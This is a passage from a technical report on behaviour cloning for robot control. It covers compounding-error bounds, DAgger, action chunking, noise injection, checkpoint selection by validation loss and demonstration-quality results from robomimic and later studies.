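Ross and Bagnell worked out how much a cloned controller can lose in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state that the expert meets at step $t$. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the learner may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. Adding up the possibilities gives

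$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon T^2,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the bound is 10 lost steps out of 100. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the middle expression gives about 5. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps. At the same error rate, the bound for a 1,000-step run is 1,000 lost steps, the whole run.

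The worst case is realistic for a pole that the controller cannot raise once it has fallen, but too pessimistic for a car that the controller can steer back into its lane a second later.

### When actions are continuous

The derivation counts mistakes, which makes sense when the controller chooses between two pushes. But a controller that outputs a continuous force almost never matches the expert's force exactly, so its error probability is 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner given $n$ exact examples of an unknown function with bounded slope can get within a distance of order $1/n$ of it, but the expected share of inputs on which it is exactly right stays at zero.

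With continuous actions, the size of each error matters, and so does what the system does with it afterwards. If every step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, then 100 steps multiply it by $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$, and an initial deviation of 0.001 ends up at 13.8. If the controller also adds a new error of 0.001 in the same direction at every step, the total is about 138. If the factor is 0.9 instead, the same stream of new errors settles at 0.01. (The factor belongs to the system with the learned controller running. In the scalar example of the previous section, a fitted gain of −0.1 produces exactly 1.1.)

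Real deviations stop growing eventually, when the robot hits a wall or its motors reach their limits. By then the run has usually failed.

### What expert data cannot reveal

A natural hope is that none of this happens in a well-behaved system. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of good behaviour. Take two runs with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is stable in their sense if constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$ exist such that, for all such pairs of runs,

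$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

A system is stable if the effect of any difference in the starting state or in an action dies away exponentially. It is open-loop stable if this holds when it plays back fixed lists of actions, and closed-loop stable under the expert if this holds when small amounts are added to the expert's actions. A pole balanced near upright is closed-loop stable under a good controller but not open-loop stable.

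Exponential growth is possible even when both kinds of stability hold. A small example shows why. The state has two parts, $a$ and $b$, and the system is

$$a^+=\pm1.1\,a+0.2\,b+u,\qquad b^+=-a+0.7\,b.$$

The learner is not given the sign, which can be plus or minus. Both versions are stable without control because the link between $a$ and $b$ damps any deviation. The expert is given the sign and applies $u=\mp1.1a-0.2b$, which sets $a$ to zero in one step.

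If the demonstrations start with $a=0$, then $a$ stays at zero, and the demonstrations contain only $u=-0.2b$ for both versions. A learner that fits $u=pa-0.2b$ can copy them perfectly with any value of $p$. But under that controller $a^+=(\pm1.1+p)\,a$, so for any $p$, the magnitude of $a$ grows by a factor of at least 1.1 at every step in one of the two versions. Copying the expert's $-0.2b$ removed the link that had kept the uncontrolled system stable, so applying no control would have been safe, though a poor imitation of the expert.

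In this linear example, a run that starts at exactly $a=0$ would still go well. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues embeds a similar pair of systems in a nonlinear problem, where an unavoidable imitation error at the start pushes the state in the direction that the demonstrations never show. Their main theorem covers a family of problems in which the dynamics and the expert are deterministic and smooth, and both kinds of stability hold. From $n$ demonstrations, some algorithm can achieve an expected imitation error of order $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as a power of $n$. But for every algorithm that returns a "simple" controller, there is a problem in the family on which the expected extra cost is at least

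$$c\,\min\Big\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\},$$

where $c$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit the slope and curvature of the controller's average action. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and over two million for 300.

A controller is simple if its average action depends smoothly on the current state alone and its random noise, if any, is the same in every state. Many ordinary neural-network controllers are simple in this sense. The theorem holds however the algorithm uses the data, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning and to methods that infer the expert's reward, as long as they never interact with the system again.

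Controllers that are not simple can stop the error from growing. The lecture slides *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, show this with a one-variable system whose sign is unknown. The same trick works in the example above. If $p$ alternates between 1.1 and −1.1, one of the two values cancels $a$, so $a$ reaches zero within two steps. Choosing between the values by coin toss also works, because the chance that $a$ is still nonzero halves with every step, although each wrong guess more than doubles $a$. This may be one reason diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the state, do well even when the expert always acts the same way in a given state.

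The second lower bound drops the assumption of open-loop stability, so the system may be unstable on its own, though the expert still stabilises it. Any algorithm that learns only from the expert's runs can then suffer exponential error growth on some problem, whatever controller it uses. The slides give the condition that the number of steps is at most exponential in the number of state variables. They add that systems that are unstable on their own are common in aeronautics but less so among robot arms.

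Both bounds concern the worst problem in a family and assume that the learner does not know the dynamics. A designer who knows them can impose a stability constraint, which limits the extra cost to a constant times the imitation error, however long the run. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning has limited compounding error if the expert stabilises the system and the expert's trajectories are spread out enough. In the example, any demonstration with nonzero $a$ would have revealed the sign.

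### Discrete actions and the log loss

For discrete actions, the outlook is much better than even the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the log loss, the negative log-likelihood introduced at the start of the report. For a deterministic expert that belongs to a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate controllers, they show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

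$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb P^{\hat\pi},\mathbb P^{\pi^*}\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left-hand side uses the squared Hellinger distance to measure how far apart the learner's and the expert's probability distributions over whole runs are. The right-hand side does not include the number of steps, so if the total reward of a run has a fixed range, the learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ regardless of the run's length.

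This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who take $\varepsilon$ as given. A longer demonstration contains more labelled steps, and with the log loss the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run stays of order $1/n$, so the error rate per step falls as runs get longer. But this benefit depends on the number of candidate controllers, $|\Pi|$. If the controller needs separate parameters for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the run and the benefit disappears.

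The result is relevant to language models, which choose from a fixed list of tokens, but it does not carry over to a deterministic expert with continuous actions. Under Hellinger distance, a force of 0.701 is as far from 0.700 as any other force is, so the guarantee would require a perfect match. Rounding the actions to a grid would restore the guarantee for the rounded problem, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

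### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy in 2011. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, asks the expert about the states that the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a first controller on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the current controller and record the states it visits. Early rounds may hand some of the steps to the expert.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
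4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new controller on everything.
5. Repeat, then keep the controller that performs best.

Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate on the learner's own states, and suppose that a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the loss over the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner makes $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average, so its expected loss is at most $u\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $T=100$ and $u=5$, that is half a step, compared with 10 steps from the quadratic bound. DAgger teaches recovery, so it helps only where recovery is possible. If a single wrong push drops the pole for good, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the quadratic bound returns.

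The calculation assumes a low error rate on the learner's own states, but those states change during training. Ross and colleagues therefore treat the rounds as an online learning problem. If the training method does nearly as well over all rounds as the best fixed controller in hindsight, then at least one controller in the sequence has a low error rate on the states it visits itself. In their tests, DAgger beat earlier methods on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

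DAgger requires an expert's time. The expert has to give the right steering angle for a car they aren't driving, which is awkward, and a half-trained controller has to run on the machine. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert watch and take over when necessary. *DexHiL* (2026) describes later methods that build on such interventions.

### Action chunking

A controller with action chunking predicts the next several actions from one observation. The robot executes some or all of these actions before it observes again and predicts a new chunk. Almost every large robot policy now works this way, although it seems to conflict with the earlier sections' findings about feedback.

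Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain how action chunking can help. In the two-variable example, the danger came from the learner's own feedback. If the system is open-loop stable, a deviation dies away while the robot plays a chunk, because the controller isn't reacting to it. The controller can magnify what remains when it picks the next chunk, but only by a limited factor. Suppose deviations shrink by 10 per cent per step and a new chunk can magnify them tenfold. Chunks of 22 steps are then long enough to keep deviations from growing from one chunk to the next, since $0.9^{22}$ is just below one tenth. If a new chunk can magnify them a hundredfold, 44 steps are enough, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the magnification.

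Write $E_{\text{run}}$ for the expected squared deviation from the expert's states and actions, summed over the run and capped at 1 per step. Let $E_{\text{demo}}$ be the expected squared imitation error on new demonstrations, also summed over the run. The theorem states that, for long enough chunks,

$$E_{\text{run}}\le c\,E_{\text{demo}},$$

where $c$ depends on how stable the system is and how sharply the controllers react, but not on $T$. The theorem requires open-loop stability and controllers with bounded slope. Each chunk must also be one that some stable combination of a controller and a model would produce, although the model need not resemble the real system. And the robot has to play the chunk. Predicting 20 actions and using only the first gives no such protection.

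Zhang and colleagues first tested this on an artificial system based on the lower-bound construction, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. Controllers with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions all reached a training error of at most one in a million, so training error alone could not distinguish them. The deviation nevertheless grew exponentially with frequent feedback, and longer chunks reduced it.

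The next experiment used tool-hang, a task in the robomimic benchmark where a simulated arm must assemble a small stand and hang a tool on it. The expert was a trained network, run without randomness and with access to the full state, so the demonstrations contained no human habits. The learners trained on 100 of its runs and predicted 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions at a time. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, however many actions were predicted. Success fell again for the longest chunks, as one would expect, since 32 actions at 20 per second leave the arm without feedback for 1.6 seconds.

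Robot arms suit this remedy because the learner usually commands positions and a fast built-in controller moves the arm to them, so the system the learner controls is close to open-loop stable. Zhang and colleagues also tried chunking on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner from the section on dynamics models, but it failed badly there because HalfCheetah has no such controller.

### How much stability explains

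Goyal's measurements cast some doubt on this account of tool-hang. Goyal played back the expert's remaining actions after the added error, without letting a controller respond. The deviation clearly grew over the first 8 steps in 66 per cent of the expert's states. Over 24 steps, it at least doubled in 31 per cent of states and at least halved in only 1.4 per cent. Most deviations therefore grow quickly and then level off. The theorem allows for early growth, through the constant $C$, but requires the deviation to die away afterwards, not just level off.

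Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, offer a different explanation. They compared chunking with delayed controllers, which compute a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. They also tried choosing the delay at random at each step, and training several chunking networks from different starting parameters. These are the success rates, in per cent:

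| Task | Single action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 simulated tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Tool-hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |
| Transport (robomimic) | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |

On Libero-90, acting on observations with a fixed delay works better than chunking, so playing a whole chunk at once can't be essential there. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why an older observation is useful. First, people pause during demonstrations, for instance just after gripping a drawer handle. The current state doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but a controller can use an observation from before the pause to determine when to move on. Second, an older state contains less accumulated error, so it is closer to the demonstrations.

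They support the second reason with a worst-case calculation for smooth deterministic systems. A single-action controller with imitation error $\varepsilon$ can have a loss of order $2^T\varepsilon$, while chunks or delays of $k$ steps keep the loss to order $(k+1)^{T/k}\varepsilon$, provided the controller predicts well over all those steps. For $T=100$, the multiplier falls from about $10^{30}$ to $2.6\times10^{10}$ with $k=10$ and to 2,601 with $k=50$. Only the comparison between these figures is meaningful, since no real loss could be that large.

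On tool-hang, the fixed delay closes only half the gap. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to an averaging effect. A chunking network learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations, so it behaves like a group of separate predictors. The random delay uses this effect without playing whole chunks, and training several real networks improves on it. The same ranking held on a real robot arm in three tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Single actions did poorly, a fixed delay did better, and the random delay matched or beat chunking.

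The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues' expert never paused out of habit, so pauses cannot explain their tool-hang result. A delayed controller, like a chunking one, does not act on the current state alone, so the lower bound for simple controllers applies to neither. Lazzati and colleagues show only that committing to a sequence is not always necessary. At 50 to 60 actions per second, however, delays no longer matched chunking, possibly because people adjust their movements far less often than that and successive recorded actions belong together.

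### Noise injection

When a system is unstable without feedback, the second lower bound rules out every method that uses only the expert's normal runs. The data itself has to change. Noise injection does this in a single round of collection:

1. Record some demonstrations as usual.
2. In the others, let the expert choose an action at each step, but add a small random push before the machine carries it out.
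3. Record the state and the action that the expert chose, without the push.
4. Fit a controller to all the data by ordinary behaviour cloning.

In the two-variable example, a push moves $a$ away from zero. The expert's next action then includes the term $\mp1.1a$, which reveals the sign that the clean demonstrations did not determine.

The method works in larger systems for much the same reason. A learner's mistakes and the added noise both enter the system through actions, so they move the state in the same directions. The noise therefore produces the most varied data in the directions where deviations build up most. Directions that the noise barely disturbs get little data, but mistakes barely grow there either. This means the noise does not have to meet the traditional requirement in control theory that experimental data cover every part of the state space.

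Zhang and colleagues prove that, with half of the demonstrations clean and noise of size $\sigma$,

$$E_{\text{run}}\le c\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{demo}},$$

where $E_{\text{demo}}$ now covers both kinds of demonstration. The dynamics need not be open-loop stable, but the expert has to stabilise them. The dynamics, the expert and the learned controller must all be smooth, and $\sigma$ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. The growth is then linear in $T$ instead of exponential. Under mild extra conditions on the errors, even the factor $T$ disappears once the imitation error is small enough.

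The clean labels matter a great deal. On HalfCheetah with $\sigma=1$, the pushes changed each of the six action values by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the noisy actions severely hurt performance, while training on the expert's intended actions improved it.

The data also needs some runs without noise, for a less obvious reason. Zhang and colleagues explain it with the system $x^+=x+u$ and an expert that applies $u=-x$, so that the state reaches zero in one step and stays there. If noise is added to the expert's input, every later state equals the most recent noise. When the state has many variables, random noise vectors almost all have about the same length, so the noisy states surround zero but hardly ever come close to it. A controller that is wrong only near zero would therefore fit the noisy data perfectly, even though the state will usually be near zero once the noise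 is removed. A single clean run includes states at zero, so it is enough to reveal the error.

The main experiments used HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated human figure that must stay upright, with runs of 300 steps. The experts were networks that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared plain cloning, noise injection at several levels, DAgger, and DART, an older method that adjusts its noise between rounds to resemble the learner's errors. DAgger and DART spread the same number of expert runs over five rounds. For each setting, the researchers trained five controllers and evaluated them on 100 runs.

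On HalfCheetah, noise injection with large enough pushes clearly beat plain cloning and did about as well as DAgger and DART, the two methods with repeated rounds. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of clean runs from none to all, and it made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. On Humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than simple noise, which they attribute to poor early runs by the learner in DAgger and overly aggressive noise in DART. Simple noise also had limits on Humanoid, because at the highest level, 0.25, the expert fell often enough to lose about a fifth of the possible data.

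Noise also helped on the tool-hang task, where half of the 50 demonstrations included pushes of size 0.05. But it works badly with long chunks. The controller doesn't observe pushes that arrive mid-chunk, so the expert's responses to them look like random variation in the data.

### Whether the expert has to come back

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learner can imitate an expert closely without repeated, adaptive queries to the expert. If the learner stays close to the expert's behaviour, it only needs data on how the expert recovers from small deviations, which one round of noisy demonstrations provides.

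The theorem supports this claim under its own assumptions, and the results on the two simulated tasks are consistent with it. Zhang and colleagues prove no theorem about DAgger and leave the marginal benefit of repeated interaction to future work, so their results do not rule out a benefit from DAgger. Their experts were also smooth networks that could be run with noise at no risk.

DAgger remains preferable where those assumptions fail. Noise explores only states near the expert's path, whereas a learner that misreads a camera image may end up far from it. In the table game, the cloned player let its peg drift to the walls, which small pushes during human play might never have reached. Contact between a robot and an object breaks the smoothness condition. Zhang and colleagues also accept that equal noise in every direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots, and a surgeon or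 a pilot would object more strongly. If the expert is a slow planning program instead of a person, asking it for more labels takes no human effort, which removes the main argument against DAgger.

Adding noise has the advantage when an untrained controller would break the machine, because the expert stays in charge during all data collection.

### Large robot policies

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers train them on far more demonstrations than any experiment above used, but *HIL-UMI* (2026) describes them as vulnerable to compounding errors after fine-tuning because expert data covers too few states.

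Goyal's measurements included GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose policy from Nvidia, on four simulated kitchen tasks. With the policy's own chunks, a small action error clearly grew over the first 8 steps in 76 to 83 per cent of states. Over 24 steps, it clearly grew in 7 to 14 per cent and clearly shrank in 1 to 5 per cent. Since replanning rarely made errors shrink either, Goyal concludes that developers should explicitly train policies to recover, using perturbed states and the actions that correct them. Lazzati and colleagues found that π0.5, another large policy, did as well on Libero with a delay as with ordinary chunks, so their explanation is not limited to small networks.

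Much of the 2026 work on these models uses the learner's own failures. *DreamVLA* (2026) adapts DAgger to a GR00T policy for a humanoid robot. The method starts the expert from states in failed runs and keeps only the recoveries that succeed, rather than labelling every state the learner visits. The policy therefore trains on complete corrective sequences, which fit its action chunks in a way that isolated labels would not. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) presents an automated system that generates successful corrective demonstrations from a policy's failures, which reduces the need for a human expert. On real robots, the RECAP method trained the policy π*0.6 on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human operators.

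These projects show that developers of large policies still consider recovery data worth collecting. They don't settle whether the data has to come from the learner's failures or whether one round of noisy demonstrations would be enough. The answer matters because, as *HIL-UMI* points out, corrections on physical robots take up hardware and operators' time and are hard to collect in many places at once.

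## Human demonstrations of mixed quality and the choice of a checkpoint

The experts in Zhang and colleagues' noise-injection experiments were trained networks. Most robot demonstrations come from people, who, unlike those networks, fumble grasps and change their minds halfway. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how this affects a cloned controller. They recorded operators of different skill, trained six algorithms on the recordings, and released the data and code as the robomimic benchmark, the source of the tool-hang and transport tasks in the previous section. Newer algorithms outperform most of the six, but researchers still use the datasets.

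### The robomimic study

The five simulated tasks, from easiest to hardest, are Lift, Can, Square, Transport and Tool Hang. In Lift, a robot arm picks up a cube. In Can, it moves a drinks can from one bin to another, and in Square it fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms take a hammer out of a closed container, clear rubbish from the target bin and hand the hammer over.

Operators steered the arms with smartphones while watching a video stream, some from thousands of miles away. For most tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. For every task except Tool Hang, six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) also recorded 50 each. On Square, the inexperienced operators took 357 steps on average and the experienced ones 185.

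Three of the algorithms were forms of behaviour cloning: a plain network, a recurrent network with a memory of earlier observations, and a two-level version in which one network sets sub-goals for another. The other three (BCQ, CQL and IRIS) were offline reinforcement learning methods, which also use success labels and so could in principle separate good actions from bad ones.

These are the success rates of the first two algorithms, in per cent, with 100 demonstrations from each group of operators:

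| Training data | Can, plain | Can, recurrent | Square, plain | Square, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Adequate | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Inexperienced | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Experienced and adequate | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Operator skill matters a lot on Square, where the nut has to be placed precisely. But the last row shows that adding inexperienced operators' data to the experienced operators' data made the plain network worse and improved the recurrent network, by almost as much as adding the adequate operators' data did. Because the cloning loss averages over steps, slow operators' demonstrations also carry more weight than their number suggests. In the last row, the inexperienced operators supply about two thirds of the steps on Square.

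Offline reinforcement learning did badly on human data. Trained on all six operators' demonstrations of Square, BCQ succeeded 14.0 per cent of the time and CQL 0.7 per cent, compared with 52.7 per cent for plain cloning. In a simpler test, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions in the Can task. IRIS, the best algorithm on this dataset, reached 75.3 per cent, while recurrent cloning reached 97.3 per cent on 100 good demonstrations alone.

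### The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss

A training run saves many checkpoints, which are copies of the network's parameters at successive moments, and someone has to choose one to run on the robot. In supervised learning, people usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Mandlekar and colleagues held out 10 per cent of the demonstrations and also ran each checkpoint 50 times in the simulator, to compare this choice with the best available checkpoint. The table gives success rates in per cent for the single experienced operator's data (two operators for Transport).

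| Task, input and network | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions, plain | 20.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 |
| Square, object positions, recurrent | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Transport, object positions, recurrent | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
| Square, camera images, recurrent | 35.3 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| Transport, camera images, recurrent | 0.0 | 58.7 | 72.0 |

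The validation loss was usually lowest between epochs 100 and 300, although networks given object positions trained for 2,000 epochs. The success rate kept rising after that, often while the loss rose too. A larger validation set didn't help. With 30 per cent of the data held out, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the Square task succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for the best checkpoint.

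The last column somewhat overstates performance. A success rate from 50 runs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the best score for the object-position networks is the highest of 40 checkpoints. If all 40 truly succeeded 74 per cent of the time, the highest score would still be about 86 per cent by chance. Noise may therefore explain much of the gap between the last checkpoint and the best, but it cannot explain a score of 7.3.

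Newer policies have the same problem. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a robotic chess task in which a policy trained on 100 demonstrations reached its lowest validation loss after about 2,000 updates, when its success rate was still zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10 per cent. The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a comparison between designs. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) compares a policy with and without an extra encoder. The version with the encoder was 4.4 points ahead at the final checkpoints, but 4.1 points behind at the checkpoints chosen by validation loss. The two versions' losses contain different terms, so selecting by validation loss applies a different criterion to each.

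*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the held-out action error of 82 checkpoints with the results of 930 runs on a real arm, which had to pick out a green ball and drop it in a basket. The checkpoints came from four kinds of policy trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict success.

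Ranking different kinds of policy by action error nearly reversed their ranking by success rate. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. The reversal occurred partly because Cowling scored the policies over action sequences of different lengths, and errors are larger for actions further in the future. Cowling still recommends using action error to decide when to stop training, but ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so that advice is untested.

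### Why action error ranks controllers badly

As with dynamics models, an average over every step can hide large errors at the few steps that decide a task. Suppose a demonstration has 200 steps, and success depends on the gripper being accurate to within 2 millimetres during the 10 steps of the grasp. One controller is off by 6 millimetres during the grasp and 1 millimetre on the other steps, for an average error of 1.25 millimetres. Another is off by 1 millimetre during the grasp and 3 millimetres on the other steps, for an average of 2.9 millimetres. Only the second controller picks up the object, even though its average error is larger.

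Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent watch each held-out demonstration and mark the decisive stretches, such as grasps and insertions. Their measure, described in *Critical Interval MSE*, counts error only in those stretches, with smaller corrections for timing and for the way the robot blends successive predictions. Across 27 checkpoints in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.61 with the ordinary error and −0.87 with the new measure, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. When the checkpoints differed only in their amount of training data, the ordinary error ranked them almost in reverse order (+0.90), while the new measure gave −0.70. The correlations were weaker and less consistent on real tasks where different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, since a policy can then score badly just for having a different style.

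Differences in style matter because several actions may be equally good. Suppose a robot meets an obstacle straight ahead, and half the demonstrations steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1). A controller that always steers left has a squared error of 0 on half the demonstrations and 4 on the rest, for an average of 2. A controller that drives straight into the obstacle has an average of 1. Choosing the controller with the lower mean squared error therefore selects the one that crashes. Training on mean squared error also produces the crash, because the error is lowest at the average of the two good actions, which is 0. Mean absolute error doesn't distinguish the two controllers, because it is 1 for every steering value from −1 to 1.

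One remedy is a controller that predicts a probability distribution with several peaks and picks one of them. If the demonstrated steering on each side varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log loss is −0.19 for a two-peaked distribution and 1.42 for the best single bell curve, so it ranks them correctly. Mandlekar and colleagues gave most of their cloned controllers five peaks. When they replaced the peaks with a single predicted action, the recurrent network's success on Square fell only from 84.0 to 82.0 per cent with one operator's data, but from 78.0 to 58.0 per cent with six operators' data. On Transport, it fell from 71.3 to 69.3 per cent with fewer operators and from 65.3 to 27.3 per cent with more. One would expect the larger drops if six people did the task in a wider variety of ways than one or two people did.

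The controller also has to keep to the side it chooses. If it chooses again at every step, it may swing left and right until it hits the obstacle. Memory and action chunking both help prevent this. The benefit of memory may be one reason why the recurrent network beat the plain one on Square by about 25 points with demonstrations from six operators, but by only 5 with demonstrations from one.

Log loss has its own weakness, because it depends on the width of each peak as well as its position. When Mandlekar and colleagues ran a controller, they replaced the fitted widths with a tiny fixed width. Suppose a held-out action lies 0.1 from the centre of a single peak. The loss is −0.88 if the fitted width is 0.1 and 9.5 if it is 0.02, but the robot moves the same way in both cases. If a network becomes overconfident during training, its validation loss can rise even while its actions improve,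 which may partly explain the results on Square and Transport.

Cowling found a similar mismatch between loss and action error in policies that generate actions by removing noise. The loss for these policies measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted action sequence, not the error of the finished actions. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the finished actions fell by up to 29 per cent.

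Some failures never appear in held-out demonstrations. The most common in Cowling's tests was an arm that stayed in its rest position for the whole run, which happened in 96 per cent of runs with the low-error Diffusion Policy and 47 per cent of runs with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. A demonstrator always moves eventually, but the idle frames before the first movement reward a policy for keeping still. Cutting these frames from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70. In the SmolVLA runs where the arm did move, action error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

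### Three defects and which of them more data cures

"Poor demonstrations" can mean bad actions, narrow state coverage or inconsistent styles. More data helps with some of these much more than others.

Random errors in demonstrations tend to average out. If an operator's hand shakes, the errors to the left and right cancel as demonstrations accumulate. Systematic mistakes do not average out, because more data from the same source contains the same share of them. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) simulated a pick-and-place task in which 40 per cent of the demonstrations opened the gripper too early and dropped the object. A controller trained on 150 of these mixed demonstrations succeeded 36.0 per cent of the time, while one trained on 150 clean demonstrations succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time.

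Whether new demonstrations help with narrow coverage depends on what they contain. Starting positions are easy to vary. As Cowling's training set grew from 12 to 200 demonstrations, the typical distance from a held-out ball to the nearest training ball fell from 19 to 5 millimetres. One policy succeeded in 1 of 40 runs with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. Mandlekar and colleagues also found large gains from more data on the harder tasks. On Square, the recurrent network succeeded 38.7 per cent of the time with a fifth of the experienced operator's demonstrations, 67.3 per cent with half and 84.0 per cent with all of them.

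However, adding more demonstrations of smooth, successful runs does not teach a policy to recover from failure. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes tests in which a robot starts from a failed configuration. A policy trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations never recovered, and adding 300 successful demonstrations by people made no difference. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery, instead of the 300 by people, raised the success rate to 52.5 per cent.

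When demonstrators have inconsistent styles, more data from the same people gives a more accurate estimate of how often they make each choice but does not make them consistent. In the obstacle example, a controller trained on squared error gets closer to driving straight ahead as the data grow. Using a controller that can represent both choices and stick to one fixes this, as does having the operators agree to pass on the same side.

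Operator skill affects all three defects at once, so the robomimic results cannot show which of them reduced performance. The inexperienced operators' mistakes may even have widened the data's coverage, which would help explain why the recurrent network benefited from their demonstrations.

### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on success

If some demonstrations do harm, the designer would like to find them and remove them. The direct test would be to leave out one demonstration, retrain and run the new controller, then repeat this for every demonstration. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied the idea to closed-loop success:

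1. Run the trained controller 25 to 100 times, and score each run $R=1$ for success or $R=-1$ for failure.
2. For each action in those runs, estimate how its log-probability would change if training gave slightly more weight to a particular recorded state and action.
3. Multiply the change by the run's score, and add up the results over the whole demonstration.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and retrain.

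For a demonstration $\xi$ and runs $\tau$ of $T$ steps, the total is

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the imitation loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the training data. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. The estimate is first-order and treats each demonstration separately, so it misses interactions such as two demonstrations that duplicate each other.

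The gains were large on some real tasks. In one, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the demonstrations happened to pair a white background with a horizontal pull. The original controller pulled horizontally against white even when another book lay on top. Filtering the demonstrations raised the success rate from 44 to 84 per cent. Results on the robomimic tasks were more mixed. About 15 per cent of the data was enough for Lift, but removing almost any demonstration worsened performance on Square.

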